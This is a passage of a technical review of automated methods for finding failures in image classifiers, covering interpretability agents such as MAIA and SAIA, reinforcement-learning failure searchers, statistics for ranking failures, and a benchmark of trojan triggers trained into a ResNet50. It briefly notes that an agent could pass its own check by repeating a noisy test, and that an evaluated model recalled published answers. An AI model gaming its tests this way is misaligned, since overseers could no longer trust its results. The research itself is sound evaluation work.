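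Collins and colleagues attribute the high rate on other classifiers to cues that many networks have learned to rely on. However, they count any label other than the requested class as an error, which assumes that the image still shows that class. A prompt that also names a banana may produce an image of a banana, and then all nine classifiers would be correct to label it as one. In the minivan test, ConvNeXt-B's correct answers showed that most of the images did contain the requested class, but there is no such evidence when every classifier has a high error rate. The researchers discount one result, a 73% average for images steered towards random targets with a large network called ViT-H, because visible defects in the images had inflated it.

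### Editing one feature of a photograph

A program can also start from a real photograph and change one feature at a time. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published such a search in October 2026. It uses a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's embedding space, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. For a photograph with embedding z, the program computes

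z′ = z + δ · v_k

where v_k is one direction and δ moves the photograph as far along it as any image in a validation set. A diffusion model then draws the edited photograph. The program counts the edit as a success if the classifier's answer changes and if the new picture, passed through CLIP again, has moved in the intended direction.

The second condition and the use of the real classifier guard against misleading edits. In one test, a direction appeared to change 309 answers when the program computed its effect from embeddings alone, but only four of those changes remained after the program generated and checked the images.

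The program searched for weaknesses in a classifier that uses DINOv3, a large image model from 2025, to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. The direction with the most successes changed the body of the car, which the classifier should rely on. The directions that changed railway tracks, with 40 successes, and graffiti ranked next. Earlier research had linked graffiti to freight cars, but the association with tracks was new.

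When an edit changes the classifier's answer, the new answer may be correct, since the edit may have turned a passenger car into a freight car. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "teacher" that compares the pictures before and after the edit and decides whether the true class has changed. The teacher is either a person or a classifier trained without the spurious feature. The 2026 method needs only one decision for each direction, because all edits along a direction are meant to change the same thing. It is also faster, producing about 14 edited portraits per second in a test on celebrity photographs, compared with 0.02 for the slowest earlier methods.

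The track edits were less precise than the formula suggests. They often redrew the whole scene, and many of the resulting pictures showed an empty track, which the classifier labelled "freight car". These pictures show that the classifier associates tracks with freight cars, but they don't show it misclassifying a passenger car. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars.

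When Bender, Kunz and colleagues retrained the classifier with the edited pictures, its average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. Classifying one more photograph correctly in a group of about 30 would raise the average by that much.

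## Can an AI agent form and test the hypotheses itself?

In the searches described so far, people limited in advance what the program could look for. SNAFUE compares pictures in a fixed pool, PromptAttack combines choices from a handwritten list, and the method of Wiles and colleagues only describes errors that a plain prompt has already produced. An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs short programs, reads the results and decides what to try next, so it has more freedom.

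### MAIA: experiments without a final test

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built around GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. MAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that most strongly activate a given part of a network, generate new images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and edit images according to written instructions. It can also prompt a separate instance of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the results.

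The researchers used MAIA mainly to describe single neurons, but also tested whether it could remove spurious features. They trained a ResNet18 on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. From the 50 most informative entries of the embedding, MAIA selected 22 that it judged to respond to the breed rather than the background. A new output layer that used only these entries correctly classified 83.7% of pictures with balanced backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A statistical method that chose 22 entries from the same unbalanced data reached 75.7%, so MAIA's experiments added useful information.

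In a more exploratory test, MAIA looked for settings in which ResNet152 gave lower scores to images of a given ImageNet class. It found only broad patterns, and none for some classes, such as "flagpole". Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that finding no pattern does not show that a network has no weakness. They also found that MAIA needed human guidance because it tended to seek confirmation of its hypotheses and draw conclusions from a few images.

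### SAIA: from a guess to a prediction

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a test that an explanation must pass before the search ends. Its agent, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. SAIA looks for visual attributes that raise or lower a network's score for an object across images that all contain the object. Such a dependency is not always a natural-feature weakness, since the correct class may still have the highest score, but it suggests which images to test.

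SAIA examines one output of a network, such as the score for "teddy bear", in rounds:

1. It looks at high-scoring images and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
2. It writes code to generate or edit pictures, reads the network's scores for them and revises the list. It repeats this until it can state a conclusion.
3. A separate language model receives the conclusion and writes 20 prompts for pictures of the object. Ten include the attribute and should score high, and ten leave it out and should score low.
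4. An image generator draws the 20 pictures and the network scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, it studies the pictures that contradicted its prediction and starts another round.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a network gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The pictures from the fourth step did not fit this well, because the highest-scoring ones showed a child directly interacting with the bear. SAIA therefore narrowed its explanation to "child interaction". The first guess was understandable, since classrooms usually contain children. Pictures of a bear in an empty classroom or a child holding a bear at home can separate the two explanations.

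Li and colleagues limited SAIA to ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. If no explanation passes the test, SAIA returns the one that best matched the network's scores. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card.

### Test models with a known dependency

To compare SAIA's conclusions with a known answer, Li and colleagues built 130 test models, each from two existing networks. Grounding DINO looks for the object and scores it. A second network then checks for the chosen attribute: FairFace estimates a person's age or gender, and SigLIP, which compares images with text, checks everything else. Unlike a trojan that someone trains into a network, the dependency is added from outside. When Grounding DINO finds the object in image x and gives it the score O(x), the test model returns:

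- O(x) if the attribute is present
- (1 − α) · O(x) if the attribute is absent

Li and colleagues do not print this formula, and their description of α is inconsistent. They call α a multiplication factor for the score but also state that a higher α means a stronger dependency, even though multiplying a score by 0.9 would hardly change it. In their appendix, the accuracy of the test models falls slightly for small values of α and collapses above 0.5, so α must be the share of the score that the model removes. For example, if a model is biased toward red buses and Grounding DINO scores a blue bus at 0.80, the model returns 0.40 when α is 0.5 and 0.08 when α is 0.9. One line in the appendix reverses this scale by equating α = 1 with no discount.

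The 18 kinds of dependency are five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as a kite in flight), and four categories of people (female, male, young and old). The researchers also reversed the stereotypes in the models that depend on people. For example, one apron detector gives higher scores to aprons on women, and another to aprons on men. The appendix lists 131 models, one more than the stated total, and 60 of them depend on age or gender.

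### How accurate were the explanations?

The main measure is a predictiveness score. A language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high according to an explanation and ten that should score low. The researchers then sort the network's actual scores into high and low with a threshold:

predictiveness score = number of pictures predicted correctly / 20

If nine of the first ten pictures score high and eight of the other ten score low, the result is 17/20, or 85%. An explanation unrelated to the network's behaviour would get about 50%.

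Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three automatic methods. The first describes the highest-scoring images in a single pass, as Hernandez and colleagues did for neurons. The second is an agent like MAIA that uses SAIA's tools and language model but skips the final test. The third runs ten of these agents separately and keeps the explanation with the best predictiveness score. Li and colleagues also scored the true description of each dependency to show what score a perfect explanation would get.

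SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions for both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. It ended above the scores of all three automatic methods. SAIA stops when it does well on a test almost identical to the predictiveness score, so it could raise its score by repeating a noisy test until it passed, without finding a better explanation. The comparison with ten agents is therefore the most useful, because keeping the best of ten runs gives those agents a similar advantage. SAIA still did better, which suggests that studying the failed predictions helped.

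SAIA's lead was smaller in a second comparison. GPT-4 was given the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from another method, and chose the candidate closer in meaning to the true one. With strong dependencies (α = 0.9), it chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other method; random choice would give 50%. If GPT-4 chose at random between equally good descriptions, a rate of 60% could mean that SAIA's description was better for one model in five and equally good for the rest, or that it was better for more than one in five and worse for some others.

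### Two attributes at once

Real networks may depend on several attributes, so Li and colleagues built ten more models with two each. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five used the same pairs, but either attribute was enough. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Condition for a full score | Agent | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
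|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA therefore found both attributes in 80% of the models that needed both and 20% of those that needed either. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only five models of each kind. Still, the difference between the agents on models that needed both attributes is unlikely to be luck. If the agents were equally good, SAIA would have all four successes only about one time in 42. For models that needed either attribute, one success is not enough to show a difference.

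SAIA's final test is well suited to models that need two attributes together. Suppose SAIA concludes that a network gives wooden benches higher scores, but a beach setting also matters. If the network needs both wood and a beach, pictures of wooden benches in parks get unexpectedly low scores, which shows that the explanation is incomplete. If either attribute is enough, every wooden bench scores high, as predicted. The explanation then fails only if the pictures without wood happen to include a bench on a beach, so SAIA can pass the test after finding just one of the two attributes.

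Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly here because it stops after finding one attribute. That can explain one of its four failures, but in the other three it found neither attribute. For the bench, it concluded that the network preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had described things that tend to accompany the attributes. Li and colleagues propose a branching series of experiments that would make the agent keep looking after it finds one attribute. SNAFUE has a related difficulty, because its weighting suppresses features that only some of the synthetic patches share.

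### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two networks they had not altered. They used CLIP to score how well a picture matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8 to detect people in driving scenes. SAIA reported that CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and scientists in traditional laboratories. It also reported that YOLOv8 responded more strongly to pedestrians at crosswalks, and to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

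They then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores, with the attribute first:

| Network and object | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP: wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8: cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
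| YOLOv8: pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in real photographs as in generated pictures, but CLIP's are smaller, at only 0.01 for wine glasses, and YOLOv8's are larger. YOLOv8's average score for real pedestrians away from crosswalks is just 0.07, which would be a serious weakness in a vehicle if the crosswalk caused the difference. However, photographs of people at crosswalks may show them closer to the camera, in better light or with fewer parked cars in the way. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph and leaving the pedestrian unchanged would be a stronger test. The researchers do not report how many photographs they used or how much the scores varied.

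A classroom is one of the few visible signs that a person is a teacher, so CLIP's reliance on classrooms is not necessarily a fault. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide which dependencies are harmful.

### The agent's expectations and the generator's mistakes

A language model has learned many common associations, so it might guess, without running a useful experiment, that a tie detector responds more strongly to ties worn by men. To check for this, SAIA was also tested on models with reversed stereotypes. Its explanations of these models had lower predictiveness scores than those of the stereotypical models, although they also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's expectations, which can limit the hypotheses it considers and bias it toward confirming evidence.

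SAIA's instructions also contain hints. They list lighting, camera angle, setting, race, gender and age as possible causes, and their examples of good answers include a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. Many of the test models depend on the same kinds of colours, settings and groups of people, so the benchmark is weaker evidence that SAIA could find an association as unexpected as the one between cats and cartons.

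Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on SAIA, found a similar problem in a study of language models, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, based on the newer Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments to explain what particular parts of a language model do. For at least one of six tasks, Claude appeared to remember the published answer, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part but did about as well as a single pass over a fixed set of results. Letting an agent choose its own experiments therefore does not always produce better explanations, though this result may not carry over to image classifiers.

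The image generator can also mislead the agent. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty text, so the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials and changed its approach or ignored the pictures. In another test, they controlled how often the generator drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person". SAIA identified a tie detector's preference for men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. If every picture contains a man, the scores can't show that men matter. These tests cover obvious mistakes and a single detector, and the researchers still expect SAIA to be less reliable for rare objects that the generator draws badly.

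### Simpler loops and the cost of agents

Some newer searches rely less on the language model. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang and colleagues use one to suggest why an object detector fails, and combine its suggestions with descriptions of regions in existing images. They then use a statistical test, rather than the language model, to check whether errors become steadily more likely as the suspected property becomes stronger.

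*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, April 2026) describes a simple loop for naming what a neuron responds to. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a phrase, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response to them becomes the phrase's score. The language model is given the scores and proposes another phrase, ten times in all. In one case, the list of scored phrases began with ImageNet labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop found that "weightlifting" produced a stronger response.

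The language model supplied the highest-scoring phrase for 25% of neurons on average. For the rest, that phrase was one of the ImageNet labels the search started with. The loop failed to find a feature related to graduation clothes, which the researchers attribute partly to starting labels unrelated to it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the choice of generator can affect an evaluation. When they replaced the generator in their loop, the loop did worse on a benchmark that used the original generator, but not on a test without generated images. SAIA's predictiveness score also depends on generated images, so it may partly measure how well the explanations suit a particular generator.

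Agents also need a lot of resources when a network has many features to examine. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA is practical for a handful of features but not for a list of thousands. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues automated the choice of spurious features from such a list in a test with chest X-rays. The list came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity down into simpler features. When they trained the model not to rely on the spurious features, its accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was about the highest possible in that test.

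### Training the searcher by reinforcement learning

SAIA learns from its failed predictions only during a run, because the weights of its language model stay the same. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead train the searcher with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. They search for errors in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One model asks questions about 1,000 everyday photographs, the model under test answers them, and a third judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The reward for a question is:

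R = a · (d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, C is 1 if the answer is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. The term d₁ is high when the question differs in meaning from earlier questions about the same photograph that the model got wrong. The term d₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that began with the same two words. For a question beginning "How many", d₂ is 1 if no recorded question began that way and 0.01 if 99 did.

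These results are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that served as both questioner and answerer:

| Questioner | Wrong answers to valid questions | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained without d₁ and d₂ | 66.7% | 108 |
| Trained with d₁ only | 56.5% | 118 |
| Trained with d₁ and d₂ | 47.6% | 126 |

The last column counts the skills that the questions required, such as counting or reading signs, not the failures found. Without the two diversity terms, the questioner produced the most errors, but it repeated a few kinds of question. A search that rewards only success can keep finding the same weakness. SNAFUE has no term that encourages its synthetic patches for a class pair to differ, which may be one reason they resemble one another.

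Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the questions and answers for the figures in the table. People agreed with its judgement of the answers in 75% of 1,200 cases, so the error rates are approximate. The gain could be overstated if the trained questioner also asks more ambiguous questions, since it tends to combine several conditions in one sentence. Jain, Yang and colleagues report that their human study supports a real gain.

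The larger Qwen3-VL-8B got only 29.4% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong. The rate rose to 39.0% when the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter questioner with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the number of errors found depends on the searcher as well as the model under test. Questions about signs and logos remained difficult for answerers of every size. But a wrong answer about a sign does not show which visual feature caused it, so finding a natural-feature weakness would still require changing the picture and asking the question again.

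## How are candidate failures ranked and described?

An automated search usually returns more candidates than anyone can inspect. SNAFUE's search across ImageNet produced 50,000 natural patches. So researchers need a score to rank the candidates, and a description of each one that someone else can test.

### Scores that disagree

Five scores are in common use:

- **Gain in the target's score:** how much a patch raises the average score of the target class. SNAFUE uses this to choose its final ten patches.
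- **Success rate:** how much a patch raises the share of images classified as the target. SNAFUE's published results use this.
- **Difference in error rate:** the error rate with a feature minus the rate without it. Most work on error slices uses this.
- **Ratio of error rates:** the first of those rates divided by the second.
- **Median class score:** the score the network gives a class on the middle image of a group, which PromptAttack uses.

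Ranking two weaknesses by the ratio of error rates can give the opposite order from ranking them by the difference. In the tests by Wiles and colleagues, the flower raised the ResNet50's overall error rate on flies from 0.48% to 4.11%, and the net raised it on crayfish from 0.93% to 6.31%. The fly weakness ranks first by ratio (8.6 against 6.8), but the crayfish weakness ranks first by difference (5.4 percentage points against 3.6).

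These rates come from about 2,800 images of flies on flowers and 1,200 of crayfish in nets. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two ratios about one time in ten. It would produce a gap as large as the one between the two differences only about one time in 35.

The disagreement is much larger in the 36 additional class pairs that Wiles and colleagues tested. Four of them show the range:

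| Image and wrong class | Rate with the plain prompt | Rate with the added phrase | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robin → hummingbird | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 2,264 | 7.3 |
| Lighthouse on a small island → submarine | 0.041% | 12.5% | 308 | 12.5 |
| White envelope with a red dot → ping-pong ball | 1.04% | 75% | 72 | 74.0 |
| Lighter with a flame → candle | 5.37% | 41.67% | 7.8 | 36.3 |

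The robin ranks first by ratio but last by difference. The ratio becomes very large when the error almost never happens without the feature, so a large ratio is good evidence that the feature matters. The difference is more useful for predicting errors. Among 1,000 images of each kind, the flame adds about 363 wrong labels and the flight adds about 73.

The median that Metzen and colleagues use would probably single out the envelope, because it is the only case where the network mislabels most of the images.

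Scores based on confidence also depend on how each network scales its confidence, which can distort comparisons between networks. Suppose two networks label the same images correctly, but one typically gives the wrong class a score of 0.30 and the other 0.02. The first looks far more vulnerable, although both make the same number of errors. Metzen and colleagues note that counting wrong labels removes this dependence on scaling. Counting labels is therefore safer for comparing networks, while confidence scores can be used to find images that are close to being misclassified.

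### How common and how harmful?

None of the five scores measures how often a feature occurs where people use the classifier. For an estimate of the extra errors, a researcher has to multiply:

extra errors = share of images with the feature × difference in error rate

Suppose 30% of the flies people photograph are on flowers, but only 2% of the crayfish are in nets. The flower then adds 1.1 percentage points to the overall error rate for flies, and the net adds 0.1 points to the rate for crayfish. The fly failure now ranks first, with about ten times the effect, although its difference in error rate was smaller.

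The shares have to come from real images. Imagen generated blue crayfish about 900 times as often as they occur in nature, so anyone who used its share would overestimate the effect of a weakness to blue crayfish by the same factor.

When a labelled collection resembles the images in use, the size of a slice can indicate how common such images are in use. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which lists each slice's size and its effect size (the gap in average loss between the slice and the rest of the data, relative to how much the losses vary). In its example with census records, the slice of married people had 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58.

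No formula measures how harmful an error is, so a person has to judge it. In PromptAttack's results, the rates at which minivans were misclassified as "snowplow" and people as "ape" both reached 25% in some groups of images. A ranking by error rate would treat these two errors as equal, although the second is far worse.

### Why the best candidates look too good

Casper and colleagues used the same 50 photographs to choose SNAFUE's patches and to measure their success, so the published rates are somewhat too high. When candidates are selected for their high scores, those scores are usually partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

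Luck cannot explain the strongest results, because a patch with a true rate of 10% has practically no chance of reaching 50%. But a patch with a true rate of 35% has about a 1 in 48 chance of reaching 50%, so about six out of 300 such patches would reach it. The 963 class pairs with a patch above 50% therefore probably include some whose best patch would work on fewer than half of a new set of images.

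Researchers can correct an estimate by moving it towards the average of all candidates, which statisticians call shrinkage. The size of the correction depends on how much the candidates truly differ:

corrected rate = average + (observed rate − average) × T / (T + N)

T is the variance of the true success rates, and N is the variance from testing only 50 images. If the average success rate is 10%, N is about 18 squared percentage points. A patch with an observed rate of 30% then has a corrected rate of 27% if the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points (T = 100), or 14% if their standard deviation is 2 points (T = 4).

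A more direct remedy is to measure patches on images that weren't used to choose them. A researcher could choose patches on 25 of the 50 photographs and measure them on the other 25. This removes the bias but makes the measurement less precise. For a patch that works half the time, the standard error rises from 7 to 10 percentage points. A search that uses an image generator can create new test images instead, as Wiles and colleagues did for each caption.

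### Correcting for many tests

Researchers must also decide which candidates are real. They usually use a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the example of 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist. With a threshold of 0.05, researchers should expect one false positive and have a 64% chance of at least one. In 5,000 such tests, they should expect 250.

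The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the limit by the number of tests. For 5,000 class pairs, a p-value would have to be at most 0.00001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

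and reports the first k findings. If 1,000 of 5,000 p-values are at most 0.01, all 1,000 qualify, and on average no more than about 50 of them should be false.

This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related. SNAFUE's class pairs share photographs. For example, all five pairs with "envelope" as the source use the same 50 envelope photographs. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version would therefore be safer because it works under any dependence, but it divides the limits by about nine for 5,000 tests.

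*SubROC* (2025), which finds groups on which a two-class classifier does unusually well or badly, combines both remedies. It searches one part of the data and tests the results on another. For each group, it draws 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance and counts how many are as extreme. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. However, 1,000 random groups cannot distinguish p-values much below 0.001, and a search that tests 100 groups with Bonferroni would need 0.0005.

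Wiles and colleagues calculated p-values for only two of the 39 class pairs in their study, the ones involving the fly and the crayfish, which they picked for their higher error rates. They made ten runs with each prompt, stopping each run after ten target errors or 20,000 images. The average error rates were 0.58% for flies on flowers and 2.09% for crayfish in nets, and both rounded to zero with the plain prompts. The p-values were 0.00015 and 0.00006, both well below the 0.0013 threshold given by a Bonferroni correction for all 39 pairs.

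A feature with a small p-value may still not explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that a group can have a high error rate because a program put the wrong images in it. Their method, GH-ESD, uses a vision-language model to score how well each image region fits a suspected cause, such as "bicycle at night". The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no". Errors should become more common as the score rises. On object detection, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the earlier methods.

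However, the test has a selection effect because it calculates the slope of errors against fit in many small windows of the data and keeps the steepest, which only has to exceed 0.2. If a window contains five regions with fits of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the detector fails only on the last, that single error produces a slope of 2, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, which is harder to pass by chance.

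### Captions for sets of patches

SNAFUE returns ten pictures per class pair, which a person must then interpret. Casper and colleagues tried to automate the interpretation for five of these sets. The captioning model BLIP described each picture separately, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) then used the ten captions to write one sentence about what all or most of the pictures had in common.

| What people saw in the patches | Summary by ChatGPT |
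|---|---|
| Cats | Cats in various settings and poses |
| Young children | Children and babies in various settings and poses |
| Black and white birds | Birds in various settings and poses |
| Parallel lines | No clear common theme |
| Red and orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The method worked for cats and children. For the birds and cars, it named the object but not its colour, and the colour is probably what links the birds to killer whales. It missed the lines completely. ChatGPT worked only from BLIP's captions, so it could not recover anything they left out, and a captioner that names objects is likely to omit the stripes on them. Casper and colleagues concluded that a person was clearly better at this task.

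The captions also lacked a comparison. "Cars" fits ten pictures of red cars, but it does not tell anyone why those ten fooled the network and other cars did not. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, include such a comparison. Their method, B2T, captions the images a classifier gets wrong, extracts the most characteristic words and gives each word a score:

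s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim is the average CLIP similarity between the word a and either the misclassified or the correctly classified images. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both groups equally well. Across the keywords for this class, accuracy on matching images tended to fall as the score rose (correlation −0.95). On ImageNet, B2T revealed that a CLIP-based classifier tended to label ants as bees when the caption mentioned a flower.

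The same subtraction would also work for SNAFUE, which tests 300 pictures as patches and keeps ten. If "red" fits the ten successful patches much better than the rejected ones and "car" does not, colour is the better explanation for their success.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, measured how well programs can describe such a contrast. Their method, VisDiff, captions 20 images from each of two sets with BLIP-2 and asks GPT-4 what distinguishes them. It repeats this with other samples, then uses CLIP to rank the proposals by how well they separate the full sets. The test used 150 pairs of sets, from easy (dogs or cats playing in a park) to hard (people doing yoga or meditating in the mountains). Each cell gives the accuracy of the top description, then of the best among the top five:

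| Source of the proposals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions read by GPT-4 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4V, looking at the pictures | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, looking at the pictures | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.43 |

GPT-4 graded the descriptions and gave half a point for a partial match, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% were fully correct. The image sets were cleaner than SNAFUE's because each came from a web search for a single sentence. Still, a captioner and a language model did well on differences much finer than that between cats and other objects, which suggests that the comparison set and the final check are worth adding.

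A description of one image set is harder to grade without a second set for comparison. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to ask questions about ten random images from the set, and keeps an answer only if CLIP-style embeddings support it for at least 80% of the whole set. On sets of photographs that shared a web caption, a language model gave the descriptions from *ImageSet2Text* an average score of 0.345 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that captioned a single image scored 0.302, so looking at the whole set helped only a little.

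There seems to be no published test of newer models on sets of adversarial patches, but two related benchmarks suggest that the models they tested had difficulty finding what pictures share. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) gave models two scenes and a list of objects and asked which objects appeared in both. The best model, GPT-4o, gave exactly the right set in 35% of cases, although models did well at recognising objects in one scene. *DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about small differences and common features in pairs of large photographs. Gemini-3-Pro answered 58.1% correctly and people 98.3%. SNAFUE's patches are small pictures, often with one prominent subject, so captioning them may be easier, but the model would have to compare ten pictures without a list of possible answers.

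A more relevant measure is whether a description predicts what the network does. SAIA tests its own explanations this way, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the idea to single features of image networks. GPT-5.6-Terra receives a description of a feature and two images, and predicts which image activates the feature more. The benchmark covers 1,000 features with five image pairs each. A similar test for SNAFUE could give a model the description "red and orange cars" and two new patches, and ask which patch makes the network more likely to output "fiddler crab". Guessing would be right half the time, and the broader description "vehicles, mainly cars" would do no better if both patches showed cars.

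### Lookalikes, mixed sets and several possible causes

Some patches that fool the network reveal little about it. Casper and colleagues describe three such cases, each of which needs a different check.

The African elephants that made the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant look like the target class. A WordNet rule like the one Wiles and colleagues used could catch many such lookalikes, since the two elephant classes have the same parent. SNAFUE could reject any patch that the network assigns to a sibling of the target, although this would also remove a few surprising finds among related classes.

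The patches that turned damselflies into dragonflies had no visible theme. The weakness may still be real, since the patches may work on new images. They may represent several different features, or one that is hard to put into words. Metzen and colleagues give geometric layout as an example of something that is hard to express in a prompt. In one picture of a crayfish misclassified as a fence, Wiles and colleagues found the cause easy to see but hard to describe in a short caption. In such cases, the pictures are a better record than a forced description.

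The patches that made the classifier mistake redbones for vizslas shared five features that might have caused the error, including eyes and noses. Testing every combination of these features requires 32 versions of each picture, but it can reveal causes that would be missed by using an image editor to remove one feature at a time. If eyes and noses are each enough to cause the error, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

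Metzen and colleagues analysed combinations in this way for their minivans, by dividing the variation in a network's scores among the dimensions of the prompt. Background and colour together explained much of the variation in the score for "police van" but little of it for "snowplow", where at least three dimensions were needed. "Orange minivans" would therefore be an incomplete description of the snowplow error, even though every misclassified minivan in the group was meant to be orange.

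### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Sometimes a classifier is marked wrong because the image's label is wrong. Kim and colleagues found bees labelled "fly" and a wild boar labelled "pig" among ImageNet's training images. Other images showed several objects but had only one label, such as a desk with a computer mouse and a desktop computer, or custard apples in a grocery store. The keyword from the captions was a clue to both problems. If the keyword for misclassified "flies" is "bee", a person should check the labels before looking for a weakness.

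When a class has only 50 test images, each wrong label can change the measured error rate by two percentage points. Suppose ten of the 50 images labeled "fly" show the insect on a flower, and three of those ten insects are really bees. A perfect classifier would then have a measured error rate of 30% on flowers and 0% elsewhere, so the flower images would look like a real error slice even though the classifier has no weakness there.

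SNAFUE's success rate is less sensitive to this problem. If the network calls a mislabelled bee "bee" both with and without the patch, the subtraction cancels out the error. The choice of class pairs involves no such subtraction, so three mislabelled bees with a "bee" score of 0.9 each would add 0.054 to the average for flies, which may be enough to make "bee" one of the five targets.

Generated test images avoid ImageNet's labelling mistakes, but the class name in a prompt can be ambiguous. Wiles and colleagues give the example of "walking stick", which can mean a cane or an insect. If the generator draws a cane when the class is the insect, every correct answer from the classifier counts as an error.

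## How often do these tools reveal a flaw that was planted?

Nobody has a complete list of a classifier's natural weaknesses, so nobody can tell how many a search has missed. Researchers can instead test a search tool on a flaw they planted themselves, called a trojan, by training a network to give a wrong output when a trigger feature is present. Because they know the trigger, they can check whether the tool identifies it correctly.

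Researchers testing PromptAttack and SAIA also used known flaws, but added them from outside the networks. Casper, Li and colleagues trained known flaws into a network's weights for a 2023 benchmark of SNAFUE and eight other tools.

### Twelve trojans in one network

They took a ResNet50 and trained it for two more passes through ImageNet's training images, after altering a small share of the images or their labels. They drew the target classes at random, which makes it hard to guess a trigger from the class alone. The last column shows how often each trigger worked on validation images:

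| Kind | Trigger | Source class → target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any → bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any → albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallet → orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolf → goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any → vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any → ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy bank → ruler | 96.0% |
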